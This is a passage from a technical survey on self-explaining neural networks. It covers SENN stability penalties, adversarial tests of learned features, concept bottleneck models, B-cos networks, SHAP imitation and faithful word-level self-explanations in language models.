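The larger weights have similar values of S, so a little noise can change which one we choose. If the model with γ = 20 happened to get a validation AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.77, its S would be 0.893 and we would choose it. Its AUROC on new data would still be about 0.77, three points lower than with γ = 5.

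Something like this seems to have happened on the two tables with the most features, Christine and Fabert. For both, the procedure selected γ = 20, although a smaller weight such as 0.5 would have done noticeably better on the test data. On Christine, the penalised model scored 0.035 below the unpenalised one. Hammer and colleagues attribute the problem to the high variance of results on such tables, and suggest trying more settings or averaging over several training runs.

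The distance between neighbours may be another reason. The part of the penalty that comes from curvature grows with the fourth power of this distance, because the error of a linear prediction grows with the square of the distance and the penalty squares that error. Rows with hundreds of features tend to be far apart, and doubling the distances makes this part 16 times larger. A weight of 20 can therefore have a much stronger effect than it would on a table with four features. In the test with only two features and 2,000 rows, where neighbours are close together, even a weight of 100 barely reduced the plain network's accuracy.

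The score S also rewards relative reductions in infidelity, however small the infidelity was to begin with, and more validation data wouldn't fix this. A model with an AUROC of 0.90 and an infidelity of only 0.02 before any penalty would have an S of 0.700. If a penalty reduced the infidelity to 0.002 and the AUROC to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, S would rise to 0.705. Hammer and colleagues didn't encounter this problem because the models with more faithful scores in their experiments usually also predicted better. A safer rule would be to set the largest infidelity that users can accept, in the units of the output, and choose the most accurate model whose infidelity doesn't exceed that limit.

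### Do the results conflict?

Most of the accuracy results don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Two experiments do make the same comparison, between a model with a penalty and one without. Accuracy fell in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiment on digits and rose in Hammer and colleagues' experiments on tabular data. But the digit classifier had plenty of training data and made few mistakes, so extra regularisation had little room to help. The penalties also differ, and the small average gain on tabular data is compatible with no effect.

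Penalty weights are hardly comparable between studies, and they can be misleading even within one. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalties on ReLU units that might switch left the test error close to that of the unpenalised networks, or slightly lower, at a weight of 0.0001, and larger weights increased it. Ordinary penalties on the size of the network's parameters increased the error more than a hundredfold in the deepest networks at a weight of 0.001. This is partly because the paper averages its own penalties over the training examples but doesn't divide the ordinary ones by the number of parameters.

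The Amsterdam students' larger drop in accuracy is the only real contradiction, because they used the same penalty and datasets as the original paper. To resolve it, someone would have to run both programs over the same range of penalty weights and plot accuracy against the mismatch between scores and slopes. If both programs measured the mismatch in the same way, their results could be compared regardless of the weights. Each weight would need several training runs, because the whole effect on digits in the original paper is only 41 mistakes in 10,000.

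## What happens when the model also learns the features it scores?

Much of the evidence so far comes from tabular data, where each feature is a column with a known meaning. For images, a SENN usually learns its features h(x) during training, so a reader has to understand the features as well as the scores. The penalties described so far limit how the scores change, but not how the features change.

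### How a SENN learns its features

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned features to keep the relevant information in the input, overlap little, and make immediate sense to people, and they use a different method for each goal.

To keep the information, they train h as part of an autoencoder, in which h compresses the image into a short list of numbers and a second network rebuilds the image from that list. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, so a list of 12 numbers can't hold everything, and training h to reduce the error in the rebuilt image makes it keep what distinguishes one image from another. This error is the extra term in the training loss when a SENN learns its features. To reduce overlap, they make the list sparse, which means that most of its numbers are close to zero for any one image.

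Each feature is explained by showing the few training images on which its value is highest. In the digit model, the images for one feature were mostly sevens, and the feature was interpreted as a diagonal stroke. In the model trained on small colour photographs, the features mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When this model classified a deer as a ship, the explanation suggested that a blue background had caused the error.

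The Amsterdam students who rebuilt the model criticise two of these tools in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Sparsity limits how many features are active at once, but a single feature can still mix thickness with roundness. Displaying the images with the highest values is arbitrary, since the images with the lowest values might suggest a different meaning. The display of sevens, for example, could come from a feature that detects their diagonal stroke, their horizontal bar or the digit itself.

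### Stable scores on unstable features

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the explanation of a prediction as the full list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)), where hᵢ(x) is a feature and θᵢ(x) is its score. Their stability condition limits only the scores, which may change at most L times as much as the features. The scores may therefore change sharply when the features do, and the features can change by any amount without violating the condition if the scores stay the same.

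Suppose a model has two features, a diagonal stroke and a closed loop, and gives both a score of 5 for every image. A tiny change to an image moves the features from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The output is 5 both times, but the contributions go from 5 and 0 to 0 and 5, so a reader would credit the prediction to the stroke before the change and to the loop after it. The local Lipschitz estimate is zero because the scores never change. The gradient-matching penalty is also zero, because its rewritten form, ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖, includes the slopes of the scores but not those of the features.

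The Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the scores by the change in the features, so it can even improve when the features are less stable. If the same small change to an image moves the features ten times as far and the scores no further, the estimate falls by a factor of ten.

### The test on handwritten digits

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, checked whether this happens in trained networks. They used the original SENN code to train a digit classifier with 12 features. For each test image, they searched for an altered version that kept the predicted digit but had features as close as possible to those of a different digit. No pixel could change by more than 0.3, which is nearly a third of the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person may well notice a change of that size, but the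 digit remains recognisable.

Zheng and colleagues then compared the distances between images' features. Normally, an image's features are much closer to those of the nearest image of the same digit than to those of any other digit. After the alteration, an image's features were closer to those of a different digit than the features of two images of the same digit normally are to each other. In one example, a 9 had features close to those of a 2, but the network still predicted 9. The comparison probably understates the effect, because they searched only 100 random images for a match to each altered image but searched the whole test set for the normal distances.

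The relevance scores hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the image showed a 2, and they leave the reason open. If the features resemble those of a 2 and the answer is still 9, the network must be relying mainly on the scores to tell the two digits apart. That fits the design, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave the score network more capacity than the feature network. But this reliance undermines the natural reading of the explanation, that the image is a 9 because it has certain features.

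Zheng and colleagues also tested PrototypeDL, an older network. Its features are the input's distances from 15 learned prototypes, each of which the network can display as an image of a digit. Its scores are fixed in training, so its Lipschitz estimate is zero for every input. The table shows the distances for one image of a 2 before and after a small alteration.

| Prototype | Original image | Altered image |
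| --- | --- | --- |
| A 2 | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| Another 2 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| A 0 | 1.10 | 0.94 |

After the alteration, the closest prototype was the 0 in the last row, but the network still predicted 2. It can do this because its prediction is based on a weighted sum of all 15 distances, not just the nearest prototype. Across the test set, altered images were about as close to the prototypes of some wrong digit as to those of the right one.

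These are worst cases that someone has to search for, and they don't show that ordinary noise disrupts the features. Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025), in *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, found that a SENN's accuracy on digits held up under minor random noise but fell sharply under targeted changes. But they measured accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues point out that explanations can change while the prediction stays the same.

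### Limiting how fast the features change

Zheng and colleagues suggest two repairs, neither of which they tested. One is adversarial training, in which h would learn from altered images like theirs. The other is a Lipschitz condition on the features themselves:

‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ M‖x − x₀‖

Together with the condition on the scores, this limits both parts of the explanation, the features and their scores. The scores can then change by at most LM times the change in the image. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) states the limit on the features from an attacker's side, as an attacker must change the input by at least d/M to move the features by a distance d.

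Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image by 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. If the features of a 9 and a 2 are 5 apart, M has to be below 5/8.4, or about 0.6, to guarantee that no such change turns one into the other. A network can get around this limit by rescaling, as it can with the Lipschitz estimate. It can reach any M by shrinking its features, but this shrinks the distance between the 9 and the 2 by the same factor. So the limit only helps if something else keeps the features of different digits apart.

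*Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, one of the student projects mentioned earlier, adds both to a SENN. Its model, VSiamSENN, processes three images at a time: the one to classify, another of the same class and one of a different class. A contrastive loss pulls the features of the first two together and pushes those of the third away, and another term penalises features that change quickly with the image. The students repeated Zheng and colleagues' measurement with pixel changes of up to 0.2. In an ordinary SENN, the features of altered images again came about as close to those of another digit as the features of two images of the same digit normally are to each other, but this rarely happened in VSiamSENN.

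This is the most direct evidence that a repair works, but the students changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the limit on h contributed. Pushing the classes apart also rewards features that ignore all differences within a class. In the extreme, each feature would just stand for a digit, and the explanation would be very stable but would only restate the predicted digit.

### Variational autoencoders

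Other repairs aim at features that people can understand. The Amsterdam students' version, DiSENN, replaces the autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes each image as a small cloud of possible feature values instead of a single point. Its loss is

reconstruction error + β × distance from a standard normal distribution

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The components of a standard normal distribution are independent, so a large β encourages each feature to vary independently of the others. The students hoped that each would then capture one property, such as a digit's width.

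DiSENN also displays features differently, by varying one feature while holding the others fixed and decoding the results into a row of images. In one row a digit gets wider, and in another it tilts. But some rows are harder to describe. In the explanation of a 7, one row starts with a round blob, which opens at the left corner to form a 7 and ends as a diagonal stroke. The students found that the features still overlapped. *β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) adds to the evidence that the original results for this type of autoencoder are hard to reproduce.

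VaeSENN, from *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, uses two variational autoencoders. The first learns style, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. Its decoder also receives the correct label, so the style features don't need to contain the label. The second autoencoder learns the features that the model scores, and its decoder also receives the style, so these features can leave style out. When the students added noise to the features and decoded them, VaeSENN produced more recognisable digits than SENN did. They found no clear reduction in overlap between the features. One of the students later co-wrote *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022), which aims for a mathematical guarantee that such a method finds the true underlying concepts.

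The noise test shows that similar features decode to similar images, but it doesn't rule out the problem Zheng and colleagues found, that similar images can have very different features. A variational autoencoder is trained on noisy features, which mainly smooths the decoder, so I wouldn't expect it to solve this problem without a separate limit on h.

### Contrastive learning on road scenes

Digits are a very easy case. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) wanted to use learned features on photographs taken from cars, where the model predicts whether the car can drive forward, stop, turn right or turn left. The original SENN could not run on this dataset because it needs a large decoder and its penalty needs the Jacobian of the features with respect to every pixel. Their version, *C-SENN*, drops the decoder and compares slopes with respect to the outputs of an object detector instead of the pixels.

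To shape the features, C-SENN pulls together those of scenes with the same possible actions. It also makes a second copy of each photograph, in which noise replaces everything outside the detected objects. If Rⱼₖ is the correlation between feature j in the originals and feature k in the copies, the loss includes

Σ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σ Rⱼₖ²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first part is small if each feature stays the same when the background disappears, and the second is small if no feature duplicates another.

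| Model | Average F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.367 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's earlier SENN | 0.539 |
| Network trained on human-labelled features | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.618 |

The F1 score is 1 if the model finds every possible action and never predicts a wrong one. C-SENN did slightly better than the network that learned from 21 labelled features, such as "green light", although C-SENN's only labels were the actions. Its features hardly correlated with each other or with the human labels. One seemed to respond to the right-hand side of every object, which Sawada and Nakamura think is useful for predicting right turns. They didn't test whether small changes to a photograph drastically alter the features. Training with blanked-out backgrounds should help against some changes, but not against ones aimed at the objects themselves.

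*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCBM, which gives each feature a yes-or-no value and a list of numbers that add detail. LCBM rebuilt images more accurately than SENN on six of seven image datasets and equally well on the other, partly because the extra numbers can store more of the image. These numbers also affect the relevance scores, so two images with the same yes-or-no values can get different scores for reasons the reader doesn't see.

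### Features that nobody can name

Sinha and Zhang (2025) call models with learned features "low-trust" in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, because nobody controls what the features represent and users have to work out their meaning for themselves. For example, a model might give feature 7 a value of 0.8 and a score of 2.1. Even if the score is perfectly faithful, it gives the effect of raising feature 7 by one unit, and nobody knows what that would mean for the image.

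I think such scores describe the model's calculation correctly but don't yet explain it. A developer can still use them, for example to check whether the same feature drives many wrong predictions, or to remove that feature and see what happens. They are no more useful to a patient or doctor than any other number inside the network.

De Santis and colleagues tested whether people can supply the missing names. They asked 72 participants to pick the image that best represents a feature, to find the one image that doesn't belong in a set, and to name what a set has in common. They report that LCBM's features were more intuitive. But these questions mostly test whether the displayed images belong together, and the network may group them for a different reason than people do. In an extreme case, Baniecki and Biecek (*Birds look like cars*, 2025) produced a bird classifier that displayed pictures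 of cars as its reference examples and was still about 85% accurate. A better test would be to have people name a feature and then predict its value on new images.

*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* repeated an experiment in which software found features and then named them, and many of the features didn't seem to match their names. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) still checks a random sample of its learned features by looking at the images that activate them most. Most of these features look interpretable when the other checks go well, but the paper says this can't be guaranteed.

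### Features that experts define

Experts could choose the features instead. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this the ideal, and give the example of doctors who judge a tumour by how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue looks.

The reply works for tables. If h(x) = x, the features are the input, so they have names before training starts and can't change faster than the input does. This makes Zheng and colleagues' attack impossible, which is a good reason not to learn features for a table whose columns already make sense.

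For images, a feature such as "irregular tissue" has to be turned into a number, usually by another neural network trained on examples that experts have labelled. A model built this way is called a concept bottleneck model. The labels are expensive, and they don't guarantee that the network measures what the feature's name implies. Sinha and Zhang describe leakage, where a feature's value also carries unrelated information that helps the prediction. For example, the value for "brown wings" might be slightly higher for one species than for another with equally brown wings. They also cite a study in which the networks still gave values for features after the researchers had covered the relevant part of the image.

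Expert labels don't make a model robust either. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary bird classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network and 15 expert-defined features. They altered artificial bird images either slightly overall or by switching some of the bird's attributes. The bottleneck model changed its prediction more often at every strength of alteration, but after correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant only when five attributes were switched. A changed prediction isn't clearly a mistake in that case, since a bird with five different attributes may well be a different species. On a second dataset, with ten everyday classes, both models' predictions hardly ever changed.

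## What other ways are there to make a model's own scores faithful?

A penalty discourages unfaithful scores during training but doesn't rule them out. Researchers have also designed networks whose structure forces the scores to agree with the output in some exact sense. Others have trained networks to reproduce the scores of a separate attribution method such as SHAP.

### One function per feature

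A neural additive model such as CoxNAM has one small network gᵢ for each feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ) + g₀

Here gᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of feature i. If that feature goes from a to b, the output changes by exactly gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a), however large the step and whatever the other features are. Gradient matching gives such a guarantee only for tiny steps. We can also plot each gᵢ as a curve, and the curves together are the entire model.

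The curves can still be steep and wavy, as sin(10x) is. Their arbitrary zero points probably caused CoxNAM's wrong ranking on linear data in the study by Alabdallah and colleagues. These are easier to fix, because we can subtract each curve's average over the data and add the averages to g₀ without a training penalty.

Interactions are a harder problem. For any additive function of two features, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is zero. For x₁x₂ it is 1, so no choice of curves can reproduce a product. This is why CoxNAM's C-index was only 70.8 on the artificial data with an interaction, against 77.9 for CoxSE. The gap was much smaller on real patients, with 83.9 for CoxNAM and 84.4 for CoxSE on the cancer registry and a tie in the blood-test study. It therefore makes sense to train both kinds of model on a new table and see whether the flexible one predicts better.

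A compromise is to add terms gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of features. The cancer registry's 32 features form 496 pairs, too many to read. Ji and colleagues describe penalties that set whole terms to zero and methods that prune terms after training. Pair terms also allow many explanations for one prediction again, because part of g₁ can move into g₁₂ without changing the sum. Some models prevent this by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with the simpler terms it contains. Another design in the same survey, SASANet, trains each contribution to equal the feature's Shapley value for the model's own output.

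### Networks that reduce to a linear map

Böhle (2024), in *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, presents two designs that let features interact and still give contributions that add up exactly. The better-known one is the B-cos network. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the weighted sum in each unit of an ordinary network with

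(ŵᵀx) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the unit's list of weights, rescaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 if the two are at right angles. With B = 1 the second factor disappears and the unit is linear. With B = 2 it shrinks the output of any unit whose weights don't resemble its input. The output can't exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when the two line up. Training for high outputs on the correct class therefore turns the weights towards patterns in the input, and for images people can look at those patterns.

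Each unit still multiplies its input by a list of numbers, |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) ŵ, which depends on the input. A stack of such layers collapses into a single table of numbers, so the whole network computes

f(x) = W(x)x

Each row of W(x) contains the relevance scores for one class. B-cos networks have no biases and therefore no intercept, so the contributions account for the whole output.

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) write in *B-cos GNNs* that this decomposition establishes faithfulness by construction. As in a SENN, though, the scores can sum exactly to the output without each one matching the slope. Suppose a single unit has B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5, so the cosine between the input and the weights is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

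| | First feature | Second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 3 | 4 |
| Relevance score | 0.6 | 0 |
| Contribution | 1.8 | 0 |
| Slope of the output | 0.984 | −0.288 |

The second feature has a score of zero, but raising it lowers the output because it turns the input vector away from the weight vector. Setting it to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3. Multiplying each feature by its slope also decomposes the output exactly, since 0.984 × 3 − 0.288 × 4 = 1.8.

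For one unit we can work out the distance between the scores and the gradient. If c is the cosine, it is

(B − 1) |c|^(B−1) √(1 − c²)

In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. With B = 2 it is never more than 0.5, and it vanishes when the input lines up with the weights, so training for alignment also narrows the gap within a unit. The formula doesn't cover a deep network, where the gaps of many layers combine. With B = 1 there is no gap, but Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, point out that people often can't interpret the gradient of an ordinary network. A larger B makes the scores easier to read, but they no longer match the slopes exactly. The design also puts no fixed limit on how fast W(x) changes between neighbouring inputs.

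### How well B-cos networks do

The clearest evidence for removing the intercept, or bias, terms comes from Arya and colleagues, who convert trained image classifiers into B-cos networks and train them further. To test the explanations, they tile images of different classes into a grid and compute the share of a class's positive contributions that falls on the image of that class. A converted ResNet-18 scored 47.2% with its biases and 87.6% without them. Removing the biases did not reduce its accuracy, which was 71.2% with them and 71.5% without.

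Of the 12 classifiers they converted, five became more accurate, one stayed the same and six became less accurate. The losses were at most one percentage point, except for the most accurate of the 12, which fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. Some of the gains may come from the extra training, which the original classifiers didn't get.

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) did the same with BERT, a small language model by current standards. They tested the explanations by hiding the highest-scoring words and running the model again. The table shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points (larger is better).

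| | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BERT, best post-hoc method | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, InputXGradient | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, best post-hoc method | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, its own contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The last three rows are for the same model, so differences between models can't explain the advantage of the built-in contributions. InputXGradient uses the slopes instead of W(x), and it did worse on all three datasets. Hiding a word is a large change, and the slopes predicted its effect less well than the B-cos scores did. These tests didn't measure how well either predicts the effect of a small change.

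B-cos BERT lost about one point of accuracy on news topics and hate speech and 4.2 points on film reviews. In the hate-speech data, raising B too far also made the model overpredict the positive label for posts containing the word "black". In the test set, 49% of these posts carried that label. Ordinary BERT predicted it for 53% of them, and B-cos BERT for 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. A faithful explanation can help someone notice such a bias, but it doesn't correct it. Wang and colleagues doubt that penalties reliably improve explanations, but they didn't compare their model with a penalised one.

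Groß and colleagues tested B-cos on graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. In one test, the class depends on which halogen atoms sit on a ring and where, and eight atoms determine the answer. They compared those eight with the eight atoms that had the largest contributions, and divided the number of atoms in both sets by the number in either set. B-cos scored 0.96 and the best post-hoc method 0.83. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this measures agreement with a known reason rather than faithfulness. It is still better evidence than a heatmap that overlaps a tumour, because their model classified the molecules perfectly, which it couldn't have done without using the halogens and their positions. B-cos reduced performance more on two real chemical datasets, where the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73.

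*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the design to image generators. Groß and colleagues describe models that rely on alignment as suited to classification, and they leave regression on graphs for future work. But the penalties in SENN and IMN work for both classification and regression.

### Imitating SHAP

We can also compute good explanations with a slow method and train a network to reproduce them, instead of constraining the scores. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

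1. The model cuts an image into 49 patches and computes one vector for the whole image and one for each patch.
2. It compares the whole-image vector with the text vector of each class name, which gives the prediction.
3. It makes the same comparison for each patch vector, which gives the patch's score for that class.
4. The training loss combines the classification error with the squared difference between the patch scores and SHAP values computed from 500 altered copies of the image.

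The trained model explains an image in one forward pass, while SHAP needs 500. But the model outputs the patch scores alongside its prediction and doesn't use them to compute it, so nothing in the structure guarantees that the scores reflect how the prediction was made, or even that they add up to the correct total. The loss also rescales both the patch scores and the SHAP values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them. SHAP values of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same target as −1, 0 and 1, so we can use the scores to rank the patches but not to determine whether a patch counted for or against the class.

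Yoshikawa and colleagues wanted to avoid computing SHAP values for every new dataset. They trained one model on ImageNet with the explanation loss and one without it, and subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's. They then added 0.7 times this difference to the parameters of classifiers for ten other datasets, such as traffic signs and satellite photographs. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 89.0% to 88.6%. The next table shows how well each method's top ten patches matched those of a SHAP run with 500 copies. The overlap is the number of shared patches divided by the number of distinct patches in the two sets combined, and the last column converts it into an approximate number of shared patches.

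| Method | Overlap | Shared patches out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier before the addition | 0.076 | 1.4 |
| Classifier after the addition | 0.279 | 4.4 |
| Second SHAP run, 500 copies | 0.211 | 3.5 |
| Second SHAP run, 1,000 copies | 0.233 | 3.8 |
| Model trained on the new dataset's SHAP values | 0.328 | 4.9 |

Sets of patches chosen at random would share about two. The student agreed with SHAP better than separate SHAP runs agreed with each other. This can happen because the student learns an average of SHAP's noisy scores, which cancels much of the sampling noise. For example, if SHAP gives similar patches scores of 2 and 4, the answer with the smallest squared error is 3. The student also learns any errors that SHAP makes in the same direction every time, because averaging doesn't cancel them. One likely source of such errors is that images with hidden patches look unlike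 any photograph.

To test how much the student can learn without using the content of each image, Yoshikawa and colleagues retrained the ImageNet model with the SHAP maps shuffled, so that each image was paired with another image's explanation. This still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important patch. Much of the apparent success therefore comes from a general pattern that the student applies to every image, perhaps giving higher scores to patches near the centre.

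They checked faithfulness directly by hiding patches in order of importance and measuring the effect on the model's own prediction. The patch scores did at least as well as SHAP applied to the same model in 36 of 40 comparisons, and better than random scores in all 40. The comparison with SHAP is more informative, because scores that always favour the centre might also beat random scores.

### Naming the word that mattered

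Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to name the most important word in a text they had just classified. The researchers found the right answer for each text by replacing one word at a time with a placeholder and picking the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's prediction. They counted an explanation as faithful if removing the named word changed the predicted class.

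| Share of faithful explanations | Sentiment | Logical inference | News topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, before → after | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| 13 billion parameters, before → after | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |

The trained models' shares are fairly close to the maximum possible on the sentiment texts. Removing the teacher's words changed the class in only 34% of these texts for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. With two classes, if removing any single word can flip the prediction, removing the teacher's word will, so no one-word answer could have passed for about two thirds of the texts. A word also fails the test if removing it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, although that word clearly matters.

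The teacher can score an important word too low when another word in the text has a similar meaning, and the student probably learns the same error. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", removing either one may change the prediction little, so the method may pick a less important word.

Doi and colleagues' figures suggest that classification accuracy dropped significantly on some tasks, although they write that it didn't. After training on word-naming, the larger model's accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentiment but fell from 81% to 65% on logical inference and from 82% to 60% on news topics. The smaller model also got worse on the last two tasks. A less certain classifier changes its answer more easily when a word is removed, so part of the gain in faithfulness on those tasks may come from weaker predictions. The sentiment results are more convincing because accuracy improved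 on that task.

The training partly carried over to other tasks. After learning to name words in sentiment texts, the larger model's share of faithful explanations rose by 0.072 on logical inference and 0.044 on news topics. The model also got better at rewriting a sentence to reverse its own prediction, which it hadn't been trained to do. Models trained to rewrite sentences or blank out words transferred that skill poorly to new tasks.

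### What larger models use

The SENN, CoxSE and phone-network studies tested gradient matching on small networks. In their survey, Ji and colleagues list only SENN as an example of a gradient-based constraint and note that later models built on SENN's framework dropped the constraint. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* uses a consistency penalty on image transformers, but for post-hoc explanations rather than scores that the model uses to predict.

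Computing time is one obstacle for language models, which have an output for every vocabulary entry. By Etmann's formula, matching every output's gradient in a ten-layer network with 50,000 outputs would take about 1.45 million linear operations per training step, compared with 19 in normal training. Matching the gradient of one randomly chosen output at a time would avoid most of this extra computation.

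Steerling-8B, the largest model with built-in scores among these examples, relies on its structure instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this 8-billion-parameter model. Just before the output, it has an additive layer of concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000, which the developers built from millions of documents. The score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no named concept covers.

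The remainder poses the same risk as a free intercept, because it could produce the whole prediction. Madsen and colleagues report that the share of the prediction that passes through the concepts grows with the computing power used in training. The sum also starts at the concept layer, so it doesn't explain how the input words produced the concepts. For that step, the model estimates the effect of removing words. Its training regularly hides words, so texts with missing words resemble its training data, which isn't true for most models.

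Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the gap doesn't measure how much the concept layer hurts performance. Madsen and colleagues compared controlled runs with and without the layer and found that it hurt performance slightly, and that this effect didn't grow as they increased computing power about a thousandfold.
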